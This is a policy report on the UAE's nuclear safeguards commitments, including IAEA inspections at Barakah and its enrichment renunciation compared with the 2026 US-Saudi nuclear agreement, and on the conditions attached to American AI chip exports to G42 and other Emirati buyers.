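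Several later articles remove ways of stalling. If a state does not object to an inspector within three months, it has accepted that person. It must issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. Inspectors may communicate freely with headquarters, by satellite if necessary, and cameras and other devices may send data out of the country unattended. The state and the IAEA have 90 days to agree on any detailed procedures that either considers necessary, but the IAEA can use its powers in the meantime.

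### Limits on access

The UAE Embassy described the protocol as establishing "a procedure for snap inspections of nuclear facilities". That description fits buildings on a site where inspectors are already working, but elsewhere the state gets a day's notice. Visits take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them. When the IAEA wants access to settle a question, it must usually let the state explain first, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

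Outside the declared places, access is narrower still. The IAEA can ask to visit any location in the country, including a military base, but only to resolve an open question, and it must begin by taking environmental samples. If the state is "unable" to let inspectors in, it may offer an adjacent location or another way to meet the request. Article 9 lets the IAEA take samples across wide areas to search for hidden plants, but only after its board has approved the method, which the board had not done by 2002.

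The member states that negotiated the model text wanted these limits. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, treat constitutional and legal restrictions on access as one of the main issues in the talks. They also record that the agency's staff had suggested verifying certain imports, but that this suggestion was dropped before the talks began. Inspectors cannot force entry to any site. If a government refuses them access, the agency can take the matter to its board, which can report the state to the UN Security Council.

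The UAE accepted stricter inspection terms than the United States did in one respect. The American protocol lets the United States exclude any activity or location of direct national security significance, at its sole discretion, and manage access on security grounds. As a state without nuclear weapons, the UAE has neither right. It can manage access to protect a company's secrets, but it cannot declare a place off limits because the armed forces use it.

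### Barakah and the safeguards on a light-water reactor

Barakah is on the Gulf coast in the far west of the emirate of Abu Dhabi. KEPCO built four APR1400 reactors there, each with a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts. The first started up in 2020 and the last entered commercial operation in September 2024. Together they generate about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The APR1400 is a light-water reactor, which means that ordinary water cools the fuel. Its core holds about 241 long metal fuel assemblies, each containing a bundle of sealed rods. The assemblies stand inside a steel pressure vessel that the operator can open only after shutting the reactor down. Removing an assembly requires a crane, a deep pool of water and several days of preparation. This is convenient for inspectors because they can count the assemblies, which carry serial numbers, and they know when the operator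 could move them.

A plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, is much harder to inspect. The IAEA says that before a stocktaking the operator has to empty the process lines, move liquids into calibrated tanks and estimate what remains in filters and pipes. If a reprocessing plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms would be in doubt, enough for several bombs. When the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing, it ruled out the kinds of plant where inspectors find it hardest to account for all the material.

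Inspection of a reactor begins before any fuel arrives. The operator sends the IAEA design information, and inspectors walk through the building to check that it matches. They look for hatches or channels missing from the drawings that could be used to remove fuel, and they choose camera positions with a clear view. They repeat these checks during the plant's life because the operator could alter the building later.

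The agency uses two measures to decide how closely to watch. The first, a "significant quantity," is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than that. The second is how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) described these timeliness goals as performance targets that set the frequency and intensity of verification. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These roughly match the time needed to turn each material into a weapon.

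### One fuel assembly, from delivery to the pond

A fuel assembly made in South Korea for Barakah contains about 430 kilograms of uranium enriched to perhaps 4.5 percent, or some 19 kilograms of uranium-235. Four such assemblies make up one significant quantity. South Korea, whose nuclear plants are also under IAEA safeguards, reports the shipment, the UAE reports the receipt, and the IAEA compares the two records.

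At Barakah, fresh fuel assemblies go into a store where inspectors count them, check their serial numbers against the operator's list and use a radiation detector to confirm that the rods contain uranium of about the declared enrichment. A thief would need an enrichment plant to make weapons material from this uranium, so a detection time of one year is acceptable.

About every 18 months, the operator opens the reactor vessel and replaces roughly a third of the core with fresh fuel. Inspectors can check the loaded core before the lid goes back on. Afterwards, a seal or a camera shows whether anyone has opened the vessel or moved fuel out of it. Removing and replacing a seal leaves evidence, although the seal does not physically prevent access.

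After about three cycles, the assembly comes out with less uranium-235 and some new plutonium. The operator calculates both amounts and enters them in the accounts. If the plutonium weighs about 1 percent as much as the original uranium, the assembly contains 4.3 kilograms of it, so two assemblies contain more than one significant quantity. The roughly 80 assemblies from a single refuelling would contain about 43 significant quantities.

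The fuel assembly travels under water to the spent-fuel pond, where cameras record movements between inspections. It weighs more than half a tonne and emits enough radiation to kill an unprotected person quickly, so it can leave only in a shielded cask weighing around 100 tonnes. A camera that takes a picture every few minutes is very likely to record the assembly's removal.

Inspectors also have to rule out dummy assemblies. Spent fuel glows faint blue in water, which inspectors can see through a special viewer, and a steel replica would not glow in the same way. They don't need to test every assembly to have a reasonable chance of finding a fake. Suppose the pond holds 300 assemblies and the operator has replaced two, enough for one significant quantity. Inspectors need to test about N × (1 − β^(1/d)) assemblies, where N is the number of assemblies, d the number of fakes and β the chance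 of missing them all. For a 50% chance of finding at least one fake, they would test 300 × (1 − 0.5^(1/2)), or about 88 assemblies. The state would also have to remove the real assemblies without the cameras recording it.

The comprehensive agreement alone would allow all this. The Additional Protocol adds access to the offices, workshops and contractors' buildings around the reactors, where routine inspectors have no reason to go. The operator may have only two hours to let inspectors in. The IAEA's guide warns that another company may control some of the buildings on a large site, so the operator should arrange access in advance.

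### The IAEA's conclusions on the UAE

Each year the IAEA groups states by what it has been able to establish about their nuclear material. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, it can usually say that declared material remained in peaceful activities. If an Additional Protocol is also in force, it may be able to say that *all* nuclear material did, which it calls the broader conclusion. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), the broader conclusion requires finding no indication that the state has diverted declared material, misused a declared facility or has any undeclared material or activity.

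The UAE did not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion for 2021. The *Safeguards Statement for 2021* lists 72 states that did, out of 132 with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The *Safeguards Statement for 2022* (2023) lists 74 of 134, and the IAEA named the UAE and Paraguay as the two newcomers. Al Hammadi reported in *UAE receives IAEA’s highest recognition for nuclear safeguards* that the 2024 conclusion was the UAE's third in a row. That year, 75 of 137 eligible states received it, according to the IAEA.

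Emirati news reports have understated the result. Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA's Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025), a story from the state news agency, said the conclusion showed that "all declared nuclear materials" were in peaceful use, and Al Hammadi's report made the same mistake. The conclusion is valuable because it also covers undeclared material, whereas the IAEA could have made a similar statement about declared material in Iraq before 1991.

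The first broader conclusion came twelve years after the protocol entered into force. There are ordinary explanations for the delay, though it could also suggest unresolved questions. The old Small Quantities Protocol limited what the agency could verify until 2017, and the agency then had to assess a national nuclear programme that was growing from almost nothing. *UAE Safeguards Experience to Facilitate IAEA Activities*, a paper on the work of the UAE's nuclear regulator, describes a move to full safeguards that required qualified staff and new legal and regulatory arrangements. Many other states also wait for the broader conclusion. In 2022, 60 states with both instruments in force still had only the narrower one.

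The broader conclusion can also reduce the burden of inspection. Once a state has received it, the IAEA may combine its measures under the two instruments as "integrated safeguards", which often involve fewer routine visits and rely more on short-notice ones. In such states, the IAEA can extend the detection time for ordinary spent fuel from three months to a year.

### Published figures and confidential records

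The IAEA reports that in 2022 its staff carried out 2,975 field verifications worldwide, spent 14,066 days in the field and collected 516 environmental samples. They also maintained 1,414 surveillance cameras and verified 25,600 seals. These totals do not show how much of this work was in the UAE.

The Emirati regulator carried out 68 safeguards-related inspections and 149 export-control inspections in 2022, ANI reported. The 68 include occasions when it helped IAEA inspectors, so the figure does not count international inspections separately. It also does not show whether or how often the IAEA has used complementary access at Barakah or elsewhere in the country.

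That detail goes mainly to the government concerned. Under Article 10, the IAEA has 60 days after each activity to tell the state what it did. If the visit concerned a question or inconsistency, the agency must report the outcome within 30 days of establishing it. Article 15 requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency gives its full annual safeguards report to member governments and publishes the summary statement. A state's declarations and its detailed arrangements with the agency normally stay confidential.

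An outsider can therefore confirm which obligations the UAE accepted and what the inspectors concluded. The public summaries do not cover whether the UAE ever delayed a visit, disputed a request or asked for managed access. The broader conclusion makes a serious unresolved dispute in 2022, 2023 or 2024 unlikely, but it is little evidence of how willingly officials gave inspectors access.

### How demanding the test was

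The UAE accepted inspection obligations that cover the whole country. IAEA inspectors can ask to see any building at the Barakah nuclear power plant, sometimes with two hours' notice, and to take samples at places with no declared connection to nuclear energy. The government cannot refuse simply because a place has military uses. These terms have applied since 2010 and do not expire when a reactor is finished or a supplier has been paid.

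However, the inspectors asked for little that the UAE had reason to withhold. The country has one nuclear power plant site and no enrichment or reprocessing plant. A Korean company built the reactors to its own design, so most of the valuable technical secrets belonged to foreigners. The IAEA also had long experience with light-water reactors. Inspection also served the operator's interests, because foreign suppliers of fuel and equipment expected it.

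When West Germany and Japan were deciding whether to join the NPT, both worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while the nuclear powers' industries would be exempt. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, President Johnson's 1967 offer to open American civilian plants to the same safeguards was critical to persuading them to join. The UAE had no comparable industry to protect in 2009.

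The protocol's hardest test in the UAE would probably come at the trading companies and warehouses of Dubai, where A. Q. Khan's network once operated, rather than at Barakah. Hiroshima for Peace still found it unclear in 2022 how effectively the UAE was applying its export controls. If the IAEA had an unresolved question about a shipment of centrifuge parts, it could ask to take samples at the warehouse that had handled the shipment. The government would then have to side with either the inspectors or a private firm that had customers to protect.

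## How far the renunciation has held, 2015–2026

The IAEA's conclusions for 2022 to 2024 are good evidence that the UAE was not secretly enriching uranium, but they reveal little about how willingly its government continued to forgo enrichment. Deals with other countries strained that willingness in 2015, when the United States and other powers accepted enrichment in Iran, and again in 2026, when the United States signed an agreement that could lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

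### The ambassador's telephone call

In September 2015, two months after the Iran nuclear deal, Representative Ed Royce told a congressional hearing about a phone call with the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba. Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Al Otaiba had told him that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by the 2009 agreement. The Associated Press asked Royce about the call a month later, in a report that CBS News ran as *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium*. Royce said the ambassador had told him, "Your worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich," and had added that America's friends would now want the same right.

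Royce is the only source for these words, and he opposed the Iran deal partly because he expected it to spread enrichment. He also conceded that Al Otaiba had not explicitly said the UAE was walking away. But the embassy did not deny the conversation. It told the AP in a single sentence that the government had "not formally changed its views" on the agreement, and "formally" left room for a private complaint.

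There is no sign that the complaint went any further. On 10 September, a congressman asked Frank Klotz, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whether the UAE had tried to drop the ban on enrichment. Klotz said he knew of no such attempt.

Al Otaiba gave a clearer answer at the Brookings Institution in Washington on 31 May 2016. "We are not planning to change our position," he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *UAE Still Committed to Nuclear Pact* (2016). He added that the UAE had adopted the gold standard as a model for others. He also saw some merit in the Iran deal, calling an Iranian weapon "virtually impossible" for the next 15 years, according to Brookings's transcript (2016), but he worried about what would happen when the restrictions ended.

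The Iran deal could not have released the UAE from its promise, because Article 7 of the 2009 agreement makes no exception for what a rival is allowed to do. The equal-terms clause probably did not apply either, because it concerns American terms for nuclear cooperation and the United States had not signed a 123 agreement with Iran. The UAE kept building Barakah under the 2009 terms.

Al Otaiba returned to the subject in April 2021, when the United States was considering whether to rejoin the Iran deal. *UAE Official Says US in Driver's Seat for Stronger Iran Deal* (2021), a Reuters report carried by The Algemeiner, quotes him asking what would stop another country in the region from demanding "the same deal that the Iranians got". He was arguing for tougher terms for Iran and did not threaten that the UAE would enrich. But he made the same argument Royce had attributed to him in 2015, that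 a country's willingness to forgo enrichment depends on what its neighbours are allowed.

### Why few states copied the UAE

The United States has 26 civil nuclear cooperation agreements covering 50 countries, according to Department of Energy figures cited in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Very few contain a legal renunciation like the UAE's. The AP reported in 2015 that governments have resisted giving up enrichment forever. A country also has little reason to give it up if it expects to get American reactors and fuel anyway.

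Several governments did get better terms. The Arms Control Association described the main cases:

- Japan obtained advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel for its civilian programme.
- South Korea's agreement contains a path to enrichment below 20 percent, if a high-level joint commission agrees. The United States long opposed using it, but Trump dropped that opposition in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating over a Korean programme that would not use American technology.
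- India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, negotiated its agreement in 2006 without an Additional Protocol. It later signed one that critics consider weak.
- Argentina and Brazil also obtained agreements without the protocol, though they already had a joint system for accounting for nuclear material.

These countries had nuclear industries of their own, and India also had nuclear weapons. The UAE had neither in 2009, so it had less bargaining power and less to lose. Saudi Arabia also had no power reactors, but it held out for longer and had larger ambitions. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "to go for the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. By July 2024 it had reportedly approved Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies, but no American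 ones, to bid for its first reactors, so it could plausibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

### What Saudi Arabia obtained

American and Saudi officials negotiated for more than a decade, but the talks repeatedly stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. *Trump Nuclear Deal Could Let Saudis Enrich Fuel, Make Bombs* (Sanger and Broad, 2026) reports that the Saudis considered the inspection rules too intrusive, although more than 140 other countries had accepted them.

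The Trump administration dropped both conditions. In November 2025 it sent Congress the report that a 2020 defence law requires to justify an agreement without the protocol. Trump approved the final text on 16 July 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on 20 July, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed on 22 July. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, with a separate safeguards agreement and two classified side letters.

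| Subject | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned in the country | Possible if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study |
| Highest level of enrichment | None allowed | 5 percent uranium-235, or up to 20 percent after a second study |
| Reprocessing | Banned in the country | No renunciation |
| Additional Protocol | Required before American exports | Not required |
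| Short-notice IAEA visits | Any building on a nuclear site | Covered sites only |
| An open question about another location | The IAEA may ask for access | The two governments consult the IAEA |

The enrichment study starts when the agreement takes effect. If that happens in December 2026, the study should end around December 2028. Officials are to consider which technology might suit a Saudi plant, how well the IAEA could safeguard it and what the proliferation risks would be. The ceilings of 5 and 20 percent apply to a plant that uses American technology. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the United States has never transferred such technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

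Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and operate in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association doubted that this would keep the technology secret. Information could leak during the joint study or through the Saudi nuclear regulator, and the kingdom could seize the plant if relations with Washington broke down.

The Wall Street Journal reported a further term that is not in the public text. If the study did not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment after ten years, alone or with another supplier. The Arms Control Association thought the side letters might contain this term. If the report is accurate, the American restraint on Saudi enrichment could last only ten years, whereas the UAE's ban has no expiry date.

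### The covered-sites model

The bilateral safeguards agreement borrows much from the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would apply it, and the agency's board must approve it before any cooperative nuclear activities begin. Saudi Arabia would declare the covered sites, describe the buildings where joint work takes place and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors would give the same notice of a visit as under the protocol and could take environmental samples.

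The main difference is where inspectors may go. All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and related research under the cooperation agreement must take place at a covered site. A mine or mill that Saudi Arabia developed by itself, or a building it had never declared, would apparently fall outside the arrangement.

If the IAEA learned that a warehouse in the UAE had received centrifuge parts for a secret programme, it could ask to take samples there under the Additional Protocol. The Saudi arrangement does not appear to give the agency that right at a warehouse in Riyadh. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the American and Saudi governments only commit to consulting the IAEA "without delay" on how to resolve it. Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement would still apply to its nuclear material throughout the country, but an agreement of that kind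 failed to uncover Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

The covered-sites model would therefore help inspectors notice if someone misused American equipment or diverted material from a joint project, but it would do far less to help them find a second programme elsewhere in the country.

### Trump's statements and the signed text

On 23 July, the day after his administration announced the agreement, Trump contradicted it in a post that said "There will be no enrichment of material!" (Michigan Public, 2026). He also made approval "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and other Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. The signed text contains neither condition. FDD's *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) noted that the post cast doubt on the plan to explore an enrichment plant under American control.

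The administration nevertheless sent the text to Congress without adding either condition. White House officials said the president's position had not changed and cooperation would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the accords, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them publicly. The kingdom has long said it would recognise Israel only in return for a clear path to Palestinian statehood.

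Trump could enforce both conditions for a while without amending the agreement. It takes effect only when the two governments exchange diplomatic letters, so he can delay it until Saudi Arabia recognises Israel. He can also refuse the written consent that enrichment requires. But the joint study would end no earlier than December 2028, a few weeks before he leaves office, and a social media post would not bind his successor. The signed text is therefore a better guide than the post to what enrichment Saudi Arabia may eventually be allowed to do.

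### The arguments over the agreement

Supporters of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement mostly argue that Saudi Arabia will build reactors anyway and that the United States should supply them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the kingdom could have turned to China or Russia. ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) quotes him as saying in July, "We're not the only show in town but we're the best show in town." The American company Westinghouse could win reactor orders worth tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright's assurance that the terms "uphold the highest standards" of non-proliferation.

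The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the inspection provisions are satisfactory even without the protocol, according to *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an AP report carried by WPXI. His judgement helps the supporters' case because his agency would do the inspecting. But it is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's own explanation that it needed the protocol to look for activities a state had not declared.

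Critics cite Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's 2018 statement that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The administration's own proliferation assessment called such statements "concerning". Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead*, warned that the agreement could overturn 50 years of American non-proliferation policy. The agreement could also make it harder to persuade Iran to accept restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face. Iranian negotiators have long objected to such restrictions, and they could now cite Saudi Arabia's exemption from the protocol.

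The commercial argument is weaker than it looks. The agreement guarantees no orders, and the two governments can agree to treat non-American companies as qualified suppliers. The Bush administration made similar promises about its agreement with India, yet no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines call for an Additional Protocol, or suitable interim safeguards approved by the IAEA, before a supplier transfers it.

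Two Republicans who once demanded stricter terms now defend the agreement. As a senator, Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Senator Jim Risch, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard, but a year later he was trying to win over doubtful colleagues. In 2009 many people in Washington expected the UAE's terms to become the minimum for the region, an expectation that depended on American politicians continuing to insist on them.

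### Congress in December 2026

Congress received the agreement in August, but the 90-day review did not begin until 14 September. Four House Democrats announced a resolution of disapproval that week. Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced theirs on 15 October, according to a statement from Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026). Markey later called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East", according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

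Opposition came from both parties. JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal* reported that in September the Republican senators John Kennedy and Rand Paul joined 16 Democrats in asking the administration to declassify the side letters. The senators knew of no precedent for withholding such letters, but the administration refused to declassify them.

By 3 December the Senate had not voted. Congressional aides expected a close result, but a resolution to block the agreement would also need a majority in the House, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Reports differed on whether the review was due to end on 13 or 14 December.

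Its end would not stop Congress from acting. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or tighten it. Congress could, for example, pass a law making nuclear exports conditional on Saudi Arabia adopting the Additional Protocol, as it attached conditions to exports under an earlier agreement with China. Such a law would face the same veto.

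### Whether the UAE has used its equal-terms clause

The Saudi agreement gives the UAE its clearest grounds so far to invoke the equal-terms clause, which lets it ask for consultations when a neighbour gets better American terms. There is no public evidence that it has done so. On 23 July, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported only that the UAE's agreement lets it ask for consultations. In the same report, the Israeli researcher Yoel Guzansky suggested that the UAE might reverse course. On 1 September, the Arms Control Association still wrote that the UAE "could" renegotiate.

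Some press reports in July claimed that the UAE had demanded renegotiation, but neither government appears to have published anything to confirm this. DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) described the UAE as unhappy with the agreement, and Sherwin, Semenova and Pitt (2026), in *How the Iran war has deepened Saudi-UAE rivalry*, expected the deal to add to a bitter contest between the two countries. The UAE's displeasure could lead it to request renegotiation, but does not show that it has done so. It could have raised the matter privately, since the clause does not require either side to announce consultations.

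The UAE has reasons to wait. By early December the Saudi agreement was not yet in force, and Trump was still attaching conditions to it. Even after it takes effect, the UAE could cite only a study until the United States consents to enrichment. Washington might also withhold the terms that matter most for a comparison, because the side letters are classified.

If the UAE did ask, it would probably seek a joint study of its own or an end to the ban in Article 7. Ending the ban would need American consent, a review by Congress and a change in Emirati law. Looser inspections would be even harder to get this way, because the Additional Protocol is an agreement with the IAEA and the United States cannot waive it.

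### The drone strike at Barakah

A drone strike started a fire at the Barakah nuclear plant in May 2026, according to Emirati officials cited in Reuters' *UAE and Saudi Arabia report drone incidents as Iran war deadlock drags*. The defence ministry said its forces had dealt with two other drones. The strike came during the war that the United States and Israel had launched against Iran on 28 February.

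Early accounts establish that a drone struck the plant, but not who launched it. While officials were still investigating where the drone had come from, an adviser to the Emirati president blamed either "the principal perpetrator" or one of its proxies. In the middle of a war with Iran, most listeners would have taken "the principal perpetrator" to mean Iran.

The strike did not change the UAE's obligations, though it may have changed how the government weighs them. A country whose reactors are attacked has more reason to worry about what its rivals might build. War in the Gulf also makes it riskier to import all reactor fuel, although Barakah's reactors refuel so seldom that they could probably keep running through a short interruption in supply. An enrichment plant would give an enemy another target, which is a reason not to build one.

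### A promise that depends partly on the neighbours

The UAE's actions have been the most consistent part of its record, with no public evidence that it has started an enrichment or reprocessing programme. It had no such programme when it made the promise, however, so keeping the promise has required little more than not starting one.

The legal duty has also remained. In 2015, when Al Otaiba spoke to Royce, the UAE's reactors were still under construction. All four now supply power, so losing American cooperation by breaking the duty would do more damage than it would have then. Much of the duty's value to the United States is that it applies however Emirati leaders feel about the bargain.

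The UAE's willingness to keep the renunciation is less certain. If Royce's account is accurate, that willingness weakened within weeks of the Iran deal, even though the deal changed nothing in the UAE's own agreement. The equal-terms clause is another reason for doubt, because it has tied the UAE's position to its neighbours' terms since 2009. A hard test could come around December 2028, if the United States consents to a Saudi enrichment plant and the UAE has to decide whether to go on without one of its own.

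## What the UAE has accepted in return for AI chips, 2023–2026

To get advanced American chips, the UAE's leading AI company cut its ties with Chinese firms, and the government promised large investments in the United States. Both also accepted limits on who may use the chips. American officials and companies do most of the outside checking, under largely confidential terms. No published document gives the IAEA or any other international body access to an Emirati AI cluster.

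### Licences and the break with China

The United States can set conditions because sellers need its permission to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sorts countries into groups. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to that group, so Nvidia and other sellers had to apply before shipping such chips to the UAE, and BIS could refuse or attach conditions.

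G42 was the main Emirati buyer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. American lawmakers were already questioning G42's investments and dealings in China. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. In 2024 it obtained export licences for Nvidia chips and formed a partnership with Microsoft.

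G42 gave up more here than the UAE did in 2009, because G42 ended working relationships, while the UAE had no enrichment industry to lose. But the concession only restricted whom G42 dealt with, and gave no one access to a data centre.

### Microsoft's assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the two companies developed themselves in consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and that American lawmakers and security officials helped shape them.

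The agreement's text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft may enter a G42 data centre, which records it may demand or what happens if G42 breaks the standards. Microsoft has a reason to enforce them, because it also depends on American export approvals. But as an investor in G42, it would lose money if a scandal cut off G42's supply of chips, whereas the IAEA has no financial stake in the plants it inspects.

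### The framework of May 2025 and G42's first large licence

The American and Emirati governments announced an AI partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE committed to match its domestic investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. Neither government appears to have published the full framework. The most specific public account of the framework's checks is still Ambassador Al Otaiba's promise of audits and joint oversight. He did not explain who would choose the auditors or whether anyone would see their findings.

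Chip exports were slow to follow. Bloomberg reported that in October 2025 the United States approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments. G42 was still waiting for approval, although Sheikh Tahnoon and its executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year. According to Semafor, the company could offer little more because its security already met industry standards.

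A month later the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most powerful chips. If each needed about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, they would draw 70 megawatts, about a third of the 200 megawatts planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE. The department made its approval conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not publish them, so the public does not know whether G42 must report only the number and location of its chips or also what they compute.

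In January 2026 the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration, part of a US economic security initiative. The embassy lists the declaration among the commitments that protect American technology, but mentions no inspections under it. The embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with The National's report in late October that even the first 200 were still to come.

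### What G42 can see inside its own clusters

The security system that G42 now presents to Washington as a reassurance began partly as a way to keep foreign governments from obtaining Emirati data. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American prosecutors obtain data from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft even when it is stored abroad, and China has passed similar laws. According to Semafor, the UAE saw such laws as a threat to its control over sensitive data.

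G42 builds its data centres only with hardware from Western countries. It keeps the computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems so that an intruder cannot reach the servers through them. It screens customers, staff and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites. This ban helped G42 obtain chips, but it could keep out inspectors under a US–China agreement, since the inspectorate would probably include Chinese staff.

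G42 also collects continuous readings from its equipment. These can reveal changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to worry security officials. Compute verification would need much the same information, but here G42 collects it and decides what to do about it. An outside inspector would need a way to confirm that G42 had not altered or withheld the readings.

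G42's pilot scheme, the "common operating picture", is meant to give American partners a live view of American chips in the UAE. According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track every workload and every "token", the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told a House committee that the scheme would help assure the United States that nobody was using G42's clusters in violation of American or Emirati law.

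If the scheme works as the embassy claims, it would give outsiders more information about Emirati chips than any other arrangement the two countries have made public. But it is a pilot, the description comes from a government promoting it, and no independent test appears to be public. Helberg called it voluntary and spoke only of clusters that G42 owns and uses, so it may not cover chips that Microsoft or Oracle operates in the country. It is designed to catch unauthorised users, so an authorised user could train a model of any size without breaking the rules it is meant to enforce.

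### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The UAE's computing sites were attacked in wartime before most of the promised chips had arrived. Attackers hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in March 2026 and damaged two of the company's data-centre zones in the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Reuters, as cited by The National, attributed strikes on Emirati data centres to Iran. In September Amazon said it could not restore access to data and resources held only in one of its Emirati zones. A verification scheme that kept its only logs at the cluster could lose them in the same way.

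The war also changed what the UAE could offer the United States. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced easier export terms in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), citing the country's support for American interests, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The bureau also mentioned the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology and its renewed promise to invest in American AI infrastructure. It did not credit the UAE with accepting any new inspections.

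### The Commerce Department rule of July 2026

The new terms took effect on 10 July and appeared in the Federal Register four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS removed the UAE from the groups of countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Group A:5, which contains the closest US partners in export control. Approved buyers in the UAE can receive many sensitive goods under an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

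The UAE entered US export-control Country Group A:5 on stricter terms than the other members. The US Bureau of Industry and Security does not enforce its licence requirement for advanced AI chips against other A:5 destinations, but it kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only approved recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | End date |
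|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | None stated |

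The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are approved. For example, G42 could not pass a shipment to an unapproved Emirati company without a licence. The approval covering government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors.

The rule does not require approved recipients to undergo audits, admit inspectors or report how many chips they hold and where. STA has its own conditions and record-keeping duties, but it is separate from the chip exemption, and G42 and Core42 cannot use it. BIS has an Export Control Officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities to watch for diversion. Such officers visit foreign buyers to check that American goods are where they should be, but the rule does not explicitly give the officer a right to enter a cluster.

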